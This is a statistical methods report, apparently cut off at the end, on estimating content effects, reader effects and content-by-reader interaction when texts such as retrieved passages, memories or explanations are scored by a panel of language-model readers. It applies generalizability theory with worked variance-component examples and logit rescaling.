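# Content effects and content-by-reader interaction when texts are scored by a panel of reader models

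## Measuring how much a text helps several readers

Language models often work from text that a person or another program has selected or written for them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches passages and places them before the question. Summarizers shorten long documents for a model to use. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, store notes on past episodes and consult them later. Models also explain their decisions, and people or other models use the explanations to predict what the model will do next. One can measure how much such a text helps by scoring a model on the same task with and without the text, then subtracting the second score from the first.

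A *reader* here is a language model with a fixed configuration, which consists of its prompt, decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word) and serving setup. The definition includes the configuration because changing it can change how the model behaves. The *gain* is a reader's score on a task with the text minus its score without it. If accuracy rises from 40% to 52%, the gain is 12 percentage points.

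Judging a text without testing it on readers takes less work, but it misses much of what determines whether the text helps. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested four models on passages that human annotators had marked as the right evidence for web-search questions. On two of their question sets, only about half of those passages raised a given model's accuracy. They argue that a passage helps if the reader does not already know the answer, the passage bears on the question, and the reader can use it. An annotator who sees just the question and the passage can check only the second condition.

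Surface measures are also poor substitutes for testing readers. *Beyond Perplexity* (2025) reports only a weak link between a summary's perplexity (how unpredictable its wording is to a model) and how well a reader answers questions from it. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), one version of a summarizer learned to stay within its length limit almost every time, but the model that solved problems from its summaries became much less accurate.

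Some tests build the subtraction into the scoring. The reader in *MaxIM* (2026) answers four-option questions about a paper from a summary alone, and may decline to answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 1/3 and declining earns 0. A blind guess is therefore worth 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 on average, so a reader that knows nothing about the paper scores zero without the summary, and its score with the summary is already a gain. (This breaks down if the reader met the paper in training.)

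### Why one reader is not enough

Suppose a text raises one reader's accuracy by 18 points. We can't tell from that gain alone whether the text contains a fact the reader lacked or its wording happens to suit that reader.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a text $X$ holds about an answer $Y$ relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of available prediction methods:

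$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Each $H$ is the lowest average surprise (the negative log of the probability given to the true answer) that any method in $\mathcal V$ achieves, one without the text and the other with it. An encrypted message contains all the information in the plain message in Shannon's sense, but its usable information is about zero for a reader that cannot break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information for that reader.

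Like usable information, a gain is performance with the text minus performance without it, but a gain can be negative. Usable information is never negative overall, because Xu and colleagues require $\mathcal V$ to include methods that ignore $X$. A fixed reader isn't guaranteed to be able to ignore the text, so the text can make its score worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that even usable information can be negative for a single case.

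The extreme case is a text with no information about the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for standing instructions that raise a model's accuracy without using the task's vocabulary or hinting at how to solve it. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, scored 89.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the best instruction found for it, compared with 77.0% with the usual request to think step by step. Two other models did worse with prompts from the same OLMo search than with the step-by-step request. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% compared with 53.7%, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.5% compared with 40.6%. (A reader's no-text score is the same for both texts, so the difference between their scores is also the difference between their gains.) Someone who tested only OLMo would have concluded that the prompt was good for any reader.

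The remedy is to try each text on several readers. In a *crossed design*, every reader in the set, called the *panel*, reads every text, so the results form a full table. If instead one reader reads only text A and another only text B, a difference between their gains could come from the texts or from the readers.

In the main experiment of *Preference Is Not Intervention* (Zhou, 2026), nine readers answered the same 100 questions with the same eight documents per question. When a document changed the scores of both readers in a pair, it helped one and harmed the other in 33% of cases. *SkillsBench* (2026) similarly reports each model's pass rate on each of 87 tasks, with and without written guidance documents called skills. Pass rates were higher with skills for most combinations of model and task, but lower for particular models on a few tasks.

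Explanations can be measured in a similar way. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had readers predict another model's answer to a slightly altered question, first without and then with that model's explanation of its original answer. They averaged the gain over five readers to avoid relying on one, and found improvements of 3.8 to 10.8 points, but an average doesn't show how much the gain varies between readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures the same difference for human readers as well as models.

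### The parts of a gain

The gain of text $i$ with reader $j$ is a sum of five terms:

$$g_{ij}=\mu+c_i+r_j+(cr)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The *content effect* $c_i$ is the text's expected gain, averaged over readers, minus $\mu$. The *reader effect* $r_j$ is the reader's expected gain, averaged over texts, minus $\mu$. The *content-by-reader interaction* $(cr)_{ij}$ is what remains of the expected gain after subtracting those three terms, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A row often has to represent a text together with its questions, since the same text can help with one question and not with another.

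Take three texts and three readers, with invented gains in percentage points and no noise:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Text mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text A | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Text B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Text C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Reader mean | 11 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The grand mean is 7, so the content effects are +3, 0 and −3, and the reader effects are +4, −1 and −3. If the effects simply added, text B would give reader 1 a gain of 7 + 0 + 4 = 11. It gives 18, which leaves an interaction of +7. The same arithmetic fills the other cells, and every row and column sums to zero:

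| Interaction | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text A | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Text B | +7 | −4 | −3 |
| Text C | −5 | +3 | +2 |

Someone who tests the texts on reader 1 alone would choose B, but someone who tests them on either of the other two readers, or uses the panel average, would choose A. A and B rank in opposite orders for readers 1 and 2, which is a *crossover interaction*. Text B's 18-point gain on reader 1 is the largest in the table, but its content effect is zero. B is the right choice if reader 1 is the only model that will ever use it, though it would be a mistake to expect the same gain from other readers.

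An interaction can also leave the ranking of texts unchanged. *MemoryTax* (2026) compares three models' answers from memory stores built with Zep, a system that keeps an agent's memory as a graph. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43%, 43% and 45% with the store GPT-4o-mini wrote, and 66%, 71% and 87% with the store Opus 5.5 wrote. Any one model's scores would have ranked the two stores the same way. But the improvements were 23, 28 and 42 points, so their size depended heavily on the reader, and the largest was for Opus 5.5, which had written the better store.

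*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) falls between these cases. Two readers answered questions from the stores of six memory systems. Switching from the stronger reader to the weaker one lowered the best system's score by 15.6 points but did not lower the worst system's, and only one pair of neighbouring systems swapped ranks.

Reader effects are separate from content effects. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), access to skill documents produced gains of 5.5 to 22 points, depending on the model. This range shows how much the benefit varied between models, but it doesn't show which document is better.

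Disagreement about help and harm does not establish an interaction either. If every additive prediction in the worked example is lowered by 5 points, text C helps reader 1 by 3 points and harms the other two by 2 and 4, with no interaction. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with an agent's memories and the tasks they might serve in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*. In simulations where the effects of memory and task were strictly additive, between 53.5% and 92% of memories still helped one task and hurt another. The full decomposition is therefore needed to tell how much of Zhou's 33% is interaction.

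A single run per cell cannot separate the interaction $(cr)_{ij}$ from the noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$, and Zhou notes that this limitation applies to the largest component of his own results. Repeated runs help, but they reveal only the noise that comes from conditions the experimenter varies. Yang and colleagues got the same result for all 1,157 of their main memory–task pairs when they repeated runs within a session, but moving the memory to a different place in the prompt changed 10% of the verdicts on whether it helped, hurt or did nothing.

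### Shared gains need not come from information

A content effect reflects whatever the readers have in common, which can include the way they process text. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven models each prompt twice in a row. The second copy added no information, but accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and worsened significantly in none. On one task, finding the 25th name in a list, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

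The proposed cause is that these models process text from left to right, so that early words cannot draw on later ones until a second pass. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, which rules out length as the explanation. If one text on a panel happened to restate the question, it could earn a positive content effect in this way, however many readers the panel had. (Readers with a common lineage can share narrower quirks too.)

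The effect nearly vanished when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. This change in configuration makes the same models different readers in the sense used here.

A text can also be full of correct information and show little shared gain, because some readers already know its contents. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Llama 3.1-8B answered 36% of one set of questions with no passage and Qwen3-8B answered 25%, so a passage has less room to improve Llama's score.

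### What "without the text" means

Two baselines are common, and Zhou uses both. For a document $d$ in a set of retrieved documents $D$, the gain is either

$$\text{score}(\{d\})-\text{score}(\varnothing)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{score}(D)-\text{score}(D\setminus\{d\}).$$

The *no-text baseline* compares the document alone with nothing. The *leave-one-out baseline* compares the full context with the same context minus that document.

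The no-text baseline and leave-one-out can disagree completely. Suppose two documents both state the answer to a question that the reader cannot otherwise answer. Each has a gain of 100 points against no text, but a gain of zero under leave-one-out, because the other copy remains. Now suppose the answer requires combining one fact from each document. Each then has a gain of zero against no text and 100 under leave-one-out. A content effect estimated under one baseline therefore does not carry over to the other. The no-text baseline is suited to measuring what a text can do by itself, and leave-one-out to deciding whether to drop a text from an existing context.

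Yang and colleagues use a variant of the second. Both of their conditions contain the same four unrelated records of web pages that an agent visited, and only one adds the memory under test. This avoids comparing a long prompt with an almost empty one, but inserting *any* text can still change an answer. When they paired memories with randomly chosen tasks, the memory helped in 11.8% of the cases where the reader had been wrong without it and hurt in 14.5% of the cases where it had been right. Some of those memories did contain the answer, so the figures overstate the effect of simply adding text. They did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length, which would have measured that effect directly.

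### What the table leaves open

Even a full table with a sensible baseline leaves three questions open. The first is whom to put on the panel. If a second copy of reader 2 replaces reader 1 in the worked example, text B drops from second place to last. The second is what to do when text and reader effects do not add. An average then describes some readers badly, and the failure to add may come from the scale. Mayne and colleagues, for instance, also divide the gain by the room left above the baseline score, and this kind of rescaling can shrink an interaction or create one. The third is what can be concluded from a percentage split. In the worked example, the squared deviations from the grand mean total 250, and the interaction accounts for 118 of that, or 47%. This percentage is correct for the nine cells in the table, but applying it to other texts or readers requires further assumptions.

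## Theory: estimating the content, reader and interaction components

To generalize a split like the one in the 3 × 3 table to other texts and readers, we need an assumption about how the tested ones were chosen. We usually assume that both are random samples from larger populations. We then estimate how much gains vary in those populations because of the text, the reader, the pairing of the two, and noise.

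The method comes from educational measurement, where researchers wanted to know how much a student's average mark would change with other examiners or other questions. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out as *generalizability theory* in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan wrote a book on it in 2001. Brennan's shorter *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003) contains most of the algebra needed here. In this report, texts take the place of students and readers that of examiners.

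### The random-effects model

Suppose $k$ texts go to $m$ readers, and each reader does the task $n$ times with each text. The gain of text $i$ with reader $j$ on run $l$ is

$$g_{ijl}=\mu+c_i+r_j+(cr)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijl}.$$

These are the same terms as before, with an index added for the run. The difference is that $c_i$, $r_j$ and $(cr)_{ij}$ are now random draws with mean zero. Their variances, together with the variance of the noise, are the *variance components*, and they add up to the variance of a single gain:

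$$\operatorname{Var}(g_{ijl})=\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_r+\sigma^2_{cr}+\sigma^2_e.$$

The sum has no covariance terms because the effects are uncorrelated. Brennan points out that this is mostly not an extra assumption, since it largely follows from random sampling and the way the model defines the effects. The model doesn't require normal distributions, but it does require random sampling, which he calls seldom literally true but a useful idealization. It is less realistic for language models, since researchers choose the models they have access to and many of those are related.

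### Solving for the components

A *mean square* is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that are free to vary. Write $\bar g_i$ for a text's average, $\bar g_j$ for a reader's average, $\bar g_{ij}$ for the average of one cell and $\bar g$ for the grand mean. The mean squares for content, interaction and noise are

$$MS_c=\frac{mn}{k-1}\sum_i(\bar g_i-\bar g)^2,$$

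$$MS_{cr}=\frac{n}{(k-1)(m-1)}\sum_{i,j}(\bar g_{ij}-\bar g_i-\bar g_j+\bar g)^2,$$

$$MS_e=\frac{1}{km(n-1)}\sum_{i,j,l}(g_{ijl}-\bar g_{ij})^2.$$

The mean square for readers has the same form as the one for content, with texts and readers exchanged. The table gives the value that each mean square has on average over repeated samples, with an invented example of 40 texts, 6 readers and 3 runs per cell:

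| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Example |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Content | $k-1=39$ | $\sigma^2_e+n\sigma^2_{cr}+mn\sigma^2_c$ | 117 |
| Readers | $m-1=5$ | $\sigma^2_e+n\sigma^2_{cr}+kn\sigma^2_r$ | 765 |
| Interaction | $(k-1)(m-1)=195$ | $\sigma^2_e+n\sigma^2_{cr}$ | 45 |
| Noise | $km(n-1)=480$ | $\sigma^2_e$ | 18 |

The content row includes the interaction because a text's average over six readers contains six interaction terms, and these do not cancel exactly. A text that happens to suit these six readers will look like a good text. The interaction row shows how much spread to expect from this, so subtracting it leaves the part due to content:

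$$\hat\sigma^2_e=MS_e=18,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{cr}=\frac{MS_{cr}-MS_e}{n}=\frac{45-18}{3}=9,$$

$$\hat\sigma^2_c=\frac{MS_c-MS_{cr}}{mn}=\frac{117-45}{18}=4,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_r=\frac{MS_r-MS_{cr}}{kn}=\frac{765-45}{120}=6.$$

If the gains are in percentage points, the square roots of the variance components are too. Content effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, interactions 3 points, and noise in a single run about 4.2 points. So a text's fit with a particular reader matters more than its general quality, and a single run gives little information about either.

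### How far a panel average carries over to new readers

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in the texts' panel averages that comes from the content effect:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{cr}}{m}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{mn}}.$$

It is also approximately the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of the same size, drawn independently from the same population of readers and given the same texts. Once the components are known, it can be projected for any $m$ and $n$, including values that nobody has tried. Generalizability theory calls the data collection a G study and this kind of projection a D study (for "decision").

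Take a budget of 18 runs per text. With the components above, the coefficient is

- 4 / (4 + 9 + 1) = 0.29 for one reader with 18 runs,
- 4 / (4 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.62 for six readers with 3 runs each,
- 4 / (4 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.73 for eighteen readers with 1 run each.

The noise contributes 1 in every case, because there are always 18 runs. Only the interaction term shrinks as the panel grows. More runs of a single reader remove the noise and leave the interaction untouched, so its coefficient cannot rise above 4/13, or 0.31. If runs are the main cost, it is better to add a reader than to repeat one. (Each new reader also needs its own runs without any text, which takes away some of the advantage.)

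High targets require many readers. Reaching 0.8 in this example takes 27 readers with one run each, or 15 with three runs each. Brennan gives the general pattern for tests, where going from 0.50 to 0.55 requires 22% more questions and going from 0.90 to 0.95 requires 111% more.

The coefficient also estimates how much of a text's lead comes from its content. If a text's panel average is 6 points above the mean of all texts, the best linear prediction of its content effect is 0.62 × 6, or about 3.7 points. If the 6-point lead comes from 18 runs of one reader instead, the prediction is 1.7 points. The rest of the lead is probably noise or a good match between the text and the readers tested, and it won't recur with new readers.

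The calculations above assume that we want to generalize to new readers. If only the six readers on the panel will ever use the texts, the readers are *fixed* rather than random, and their average interaction with a text is part of what we want to measure. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, show that fixing the examiners moves the interaction term from the error into the numerator. For the six readers this gives (4 + 1.5) / 6.5 = 0.85 instead of 0.62. For the single reader with 18 runs it gives 13/14 = 0.93 instead of 0.29. Both values in each pair are correct, but the higher one applies to the same readers and the lower one to new readers. As Lee and Harris put it, no definition of a replication is universally correct, so a coefficient means little until the author has said which readers it covers.

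### One run per cell

With $n=1$, there is no within-cell spread from which to estimate the noise, so the interaction mean square estimates $\sigma^2_{cr}+\sigma^2_e$, which is 27 in the example. Treating all of it as interaction would overstate the interaction component threefold.

The content component can still be estimated, because subtracting one mean square from the other cancels the combined term. The coefficient for a larger panel with one run per reader can also be estimated, because it needs only the total of 27. The benefit of repeating runs can't be estimated, because it depends on how much of the 27 is noise. Tripling the runs of six readers would raise the coefficient from 0.47 to 0.73 if the 27 were all noise, but would leave it at 0.47 if the 27 were all interaction.

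*CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses estimators of this type with one score per judge and answer. It labels the remainder "residual noise", but the remainder also includes any tendency of particular judges to favour particular answers. To separate this tendency from noise, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judge models score the answers of 42 systems and collected three runs of each judgment. At first this failed because the service that passed his requests to the models was storing responses, and 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of the first run. The noise appeared to be zero until he checked the response identifiers.

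The noise in a gain also depends on how the experimenter measures the no-text score. If each cell has its own no-text run, the gain contains the noise of both scores, and its variance is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If one no-text score is used for all of a reader's texts, its error shifts all of that reader's gains equally, so it becomes part of the reader effect and cancels when texts are compared.

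### What deterministic decoding hides

Many experiments run models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Repeated runs then tend to agree, so the measured noise is close to zero. Yang and colleagues had planned to divide gains into memory, task and memory-by-task components and compare these with the noise between repeated runs. Because their repeats agreed in every case, they did not report each component's share.

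Part of the difficulty is technical, because software for fitting such models usually chooses the variances that maximize the likelihood of the data. When all repeats are identical, the likelihood grows without limit as the noise variance approaches zero, so there is no best fit. The mean-square equations would still work for a complete table, where zero noise gives $\hat\sigma^2_{cr} = MS_{cr}/n$, but the 1,157 memory–task pairs filled only about 9% of the grid of 60 memories and 218 tasks.

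The other part would remain even with a complete table. When the experimenter holds something constant across a cell's repeats, the analysis counts its effect as interaction. When Yang and colleagues resent 1,124 no-memory requests unchanged a day later, 82 of the rewards changed. They then ran a new session in which each repeat put the memory at a newly drawn position in the prompt. Position accounted for 11% of the variance in gains. Because results now varied somewhat within cells, they could make an exploratory estimate of the split, which put interaction at 32%.

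Wording can matter as much as position. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) applied 880 raters to 189 interviews. Each rater was one of 11 open models combined with a choice of instructions, answer format and scoring rule. Reversing the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged as depressed by a median of 21 percentage points for the same interviews.

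Which conditions to vary depends on the claim. A reader here includes its prompt, so rewording the instruction creates a new reader, and results meant to hold across instructions require sampling instructions as well as models. If "content" is meant to be what a text says rather than its exact words, each text needs several paraphrases, and the variation among them belongs in the error. Session and position can vary between replicates, as in the second session of the memory experiment. Repeating an identical request at temperature 0 does not measure any of these sources of variation.

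### Sums of squares are not variance components

In the 3 × 3 table, the text averages were 10, 7 and 4. The sums of squares are 54 for content, 78 for readers and 118 for the interaction, so content appears to account for 22% of the total. Dividing by 2 and 4 degrees of freedom gives mean squares of 27 for content and 29.5 for the interaction. The estimated content component is

$$\hat\sigma^2_c=\frac{27-29.5}{3}=-0.83.$$

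The estimate of the content variance can be negative, even though a variance can't be, because the estimate is a difference between two quantities that both vary from sample to sample. If texts had no content effects, their averages over three readers would still vary because of the interaction, with an expected variance of 29.5/3, or 9.8. The actual averages have a variance of 9, which is less than the interaction alone would be expected to produce, so the estimate is negative.

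So the table gives no grounds for expecting new readers to prefer text A to text C. The example has no noise, so A does have the highest average and C the lowest for the three readers in the table. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, which is reasonable for a single table, but averaging many such truncated estimates gives a result that is too high.

The same gap between sums of squares and components appears in the larger example:

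| Source | Share of the sum of squares | Share of the variance components |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content | 18% | 11% |
| Readers | 15% | 16% |
| Interaction | 34% | 24% |
| Noise | 33% | 49% |

The left-hand column describes the collected data, and it would change with the number of texts, readers or runs even if the populations stayed the same. The right-hand column estimates what contributes to a single gain in the population. Without a content effect, the content mean square would be about 45 instead of 117, so interaction and noise alone would produce more than a third of the content sum of squares. A paper that reports "18% of the variance is due to content" should state which column the figure comes from.

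### Ranking texts and predicting their gains

The coefficient so far does not include the reader component of 6. When all texts go to the same panel, a reader that benefits more than most from every text raises every text's average by the same amount, so the order of the texts does not change. *CyclicJudge* uses the same property to cancel out each judge's general leniency, since the same judges score every answer.

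Reader effects do matter for questions about the size of a gain, such as whether a text will add at least 5 points for a new reader population. Generalizability theory therefore distinguishes *relative error*, which affects comparisons between texts, from *absolute error*, which affects the gain itself:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{cr}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{mn},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{abs}}=\frac{\sigma^2_r}{m}+\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}.$$

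The *dependability coefficient* uses absolute error in place of relative error. For six readers with three runs, it is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.53, compared with 0.62 for ranking.

The gap between dependability and the coefficient for ranking can be much wider. In Lin's data, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in depression scores, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Dependability was 0.11 for a single model, wording, format and view of the conversation. Only the components that involve the participant affect the order of participants, and these made up 31% of the variance, so the coefficient for ranking would be about 10.5/31, or 0.34. That is still poor, but most of the disagreement between these raters was about how high to score everyone. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised dependability to 0.53.

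Reader effects also dominate the uncertainty about the average gain $\mu$, which is often the headline number. The variance of the grand mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_c}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_r}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cr}}{km}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{kmn}=0.10+1.00+0.04+0.03\approx1.16,$$

which is a standard error of 1.08 points. Using 400 texts instead of 40 would reduce it only to 1.01. A standard error computed over texts alone leaves out the large term, and is valid only for the six readers tested.

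### Tasks as a third factor

A gain is usually an average over a set of questions or problems, and these are a sample as well. Clark (1973) criticised studies of language for generalising from a few words to words in general, using statistics that treated only the people as a sample. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the problem still widespread four decades later. In a typical study, for example, participants responded to a sample of photographs, and the analysis treated those photographs as the only ones of interest. Tests of texts have the same problem if the analysis treats their questions or problems as the only ones of interest.

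Suppose every reader does the same $q$ tasks with every text. Each of the earlier effects can now vary by task, and the relative error becomes

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{ct}}{q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{cr}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{crt}}{mq}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{mqn}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{ct}$ measures how much a text's usefulness varies between tasks, and $\sigma^2_{crt}$ measures variation specific to a combination of text, reader and task. If an analyst averages over the $q$ tasks first and then uses the two-way model, the "content" component estimates $\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{ct}/q$ and the "interaction" component estimates $\sigma^2_{cr}+\sigma^2_{crt}/q$.

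This can change the conclusion a good deal. Suppose the 40 texts in the example were tested on 20 tasks, with components of 2 for content, 40 for content by task, 6 for content by reader, 60 for all three together and 360 for noise in a single task. Averaging over the tasks gives 2 + 40/20 = 4, 6 + 60/20 = 9 and 360/20 = 18, exactly the components found earlier. But the coefficient for new readers *and* new tasks is

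$$\frac{2}{2+2+1+0.5+1}=0.31,$$

half of the 0.62 from the two-way analysis. Half of the apparent content effect was a match between the texts and these particular tasks. With 80 tasks, the coefficient would be 0.52.

More tasks can't make up for too few readers, because $\sigma^2_{cr}/m$ does not depend on $q$. With one reader, the coefficient in this example cannot exceed 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25, however many tasks are added. Anand derived the same kind of ceiling for systems scored by a model judge and measured it on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chat models, reaching a coefficient of 0.75 with the benchmark's own scoring instructions required either two judges and 30 questions or one judge and 77 questions. The ceiling for a single judge was 0.798, so no number of questions could raise the coefficient to 0.80.

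The formula changes if each text has its own tasks, as when the questions about a document are written from that document. The tasks are then *nested* within texts. One text's questions may be easier to help with than another's, and this difference looks like a content effect. Lee and Harris explain that when components from a fully crossed study are available, the nested component is the sum of the components it mixes together. Here $\sigma^2_{ct}/q$ becomes $(\sigma^2_t+\sigma^2_{ct})/q$, where $\sigma^2_t$ is the variance in how much tasks benefit from texts in general. Likewise, $\sigma^2_{crt}$ gains a term for how that benefit varies with the reader. Giving competing texts the same tasks avoids these extra errors.

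### Intervals on the components

Estimates of variance components are often very imprecise, and their precision depends much more on the number of texts and readers than on the number of runs. If the effects are normally distributed, a mean square multiplied by its degrees of freedom and divided by its expected value follows a chi-squared distribution. The 40-text example has six readers, so the reader mean square has only 5 degrees of freedom. The reader component is estimated at 6, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 38 if the interaction mean square is treated as known.

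The content component is a difference between two mean squares, so it has no simple exact interval. Its approximate standard error is

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sqrt{\frac{2MS_c^2}{k-1}+\frac{2MS_{cr}^2}{(k-1)(m-1)}}=1.5,$$

against an estimate of 4. The generalizability coefficient is easier. For the panel actually used, it equals $1-E(MS_{cr})/E(MS_c)$, and the ratio of two mean squares has a known distribution (the F distribution, under normality). The interval around 0.62 runs from 0.40 to 0.77.

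For quantities without a formula, one can use a *parametric bootstrap*: simulate several hundred tables from the estimated components, re-estimate everything from each table, and take the middle 95% of the results. Anand did this with 600 to 800 simulated tables. In his data the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself, whereas error variances were much more precise. He therefore preferred to report the smallest difference that a panel can detect, approximately

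$$1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}},$$

which does not involve the uncertain component. For the six readers in the example it is 4.4 points. Since content effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points, most pairs of texts are too close for this panel to separate. (And 4.4 is the threshold for two texts picked in advance, so it is too low for the best of 40.)

The parametric bootstrap relies on the model's assumptions. Resampling the data avoids some of them, but the units resampled must be whole texts, readers or tasks. Yang and colleagues computed intervals over memories, tasks or episodes and never over replicates, because repeated runs of the same pair are not independent evidence about other pairs. Resampling readers from a small panel makes the interaction estimate too small, because most resampled panels contain the same reader more than once and the copies agree perfectly. It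 therefore helps to also drop each reader in turn and check whether the estimates change much.

Projections to other panel sizes can be checked against real subsets of a panel, as Gui (2026) did in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* with 24 versions of an automated essay scorer. Gui also estimated dependability separately for essays with more and less predictable wording, which revealed a difference that a single set of components for all texts would have hidden. Dependability fell from 0.88 for the most predictable third to 0.84 for the least predictable, so the least predictable essays needed more scorers to reach the same standard.

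The 3 × 3 table has only three texts and three readers, so the F distribution gives a wide interval for the coefficient, from zero to 0.97. The negative estimate therefore doesn't show that content is unimportant in the population.

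## Theory: when effects do not add, and when the scale is to blame

The variance components so far describe gains in percentage points, but effects that don't add in percentage points may add exactly on another scale. We need to know whether an interaction would remain if we changed the scale before we draw strong conclusions from it.

Consider a text that adds 1 to every reader's log-odds of answering correctly. The log-odds, or *logit*, of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is zero at 50% and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. Three readers with different starting points would respond like this:

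| Score without the text | Score with it | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in logits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 23% | 13 | 15% | 1 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 46% | 1 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 61% | 1 |

The middle reader gains the most points, the strongest reader removes the largest share of its errors, and all three readers gain the same amount in logits. The share of errors removed is the rescaled gain that Mayne and colleagues also report.

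With only one text, these differences are reader effects. They become an interaction when we add a second text. Suppose the second text adds 2 logits. It lifts the reader who starts at 50% to 88% and the reader who starts at 90% to 98.5%, so its lead over the first text is 15 points for one reader and 2.5 points for the other. If the gains were additive, the lead would be the same for both readers. The gains therefore contain an interaction when measured in points, but not when measured in logits.

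### Rescale the scores, then subtract

A gain is a difference between two scores, so we can't convert it to logits directly. A gain of 12 points is 0.49 logits for a reader that goes from 40% to 52%, but 1.74 logits for one that goes from 85% to 97%. A negative gain has no logit at all. The conversion has to come first. If $s_{ij}$ is reader $j$'s score with text $i$, $s_{0j}$ is its score without any text, and $f$ is an increasing function such as the logit, the rescaled gain is

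$$f(s_{ij})-f(s_{0j}).$$

The no-text score still cancels when we compare two texts, so the interaction in the gains equals the interaction in the with-text scores for any $f$.

When two readers start from different scores, which one gained more can depend on the scale. A reader that goes from 50% to 60% gains more percentage points than one that goes from 90% to 97% (10 compared with 7), but fewer logits (0.41 compared with 1.28).

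### Interactions that rescaling can remove

Psychologists met this problem in experiments on memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines people recalling material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls further under the second condition, but this does not necessarily mean that people forget faster there. The researcher wants to know about the quality of the stored information, and the curve that links quality to the probability of recall is usually unknown. Loftus draws four possible rising curves. Quality declines faster in the second condition under two of them, equally in both conditions under another, and more slowly in the second condition under the last.

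An interaction in which texts and readers keep their order is *removable*, since some increasing function would make it vanish. A crossover is not. Suppose reader 1 scores higher with text A than with text B, and reader 2 scores higher with B. An increasing function preserves both orders, so

$$f(s_{A1})-f(s_{B1})>0>f(s_{A2})-f(s_{B2}).$$

Additivity requires the two differences to be equal, and a positive number can't equal a negative one. The argument still works if each reader has its own $f$. If both readers share one $f$, the same reasoning covers two readers that swap places, with reader 1 scoring higher than reader 2 on text A and lower on text B. (The swap must be in their scores, because a swap in their gains may be removable.)

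The 3 × 3 table of invented gains contains both kinds. Suppose the three readers score 40%, 80% and 78% without a text. The gains in logits are then:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text A | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Text B | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Text C | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Text A's lead over text C was 9, 4 and 5 points for the three readers. In logits it is 0.36, 0.38 and 0.37, so nearly all of that interaction came from the scale. Text B still beats text A for reader 1 but loses to it for the other two. Because of text B, the interaction's share of the squared deviations rises only slightly, from 47% to about half. The readers' share falls from 31% to 11%, and the share due to content rises from 22% to 38%.

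When answers are marked right or wrong, $f$ applies to a reader's accuracy. If answers can earn partial credit, we could also rescale each grade before averaging, which can remove a crossover. Suppose a reader's grades on two questions are 5 and 5 out of 10 with text A, and 1 and 8 with text B. Text A has the higher average, 5 compared with 4.5, but if we square the grades first, text B has the higher average, 32.5 compared with 25.

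### How often the distinction matters

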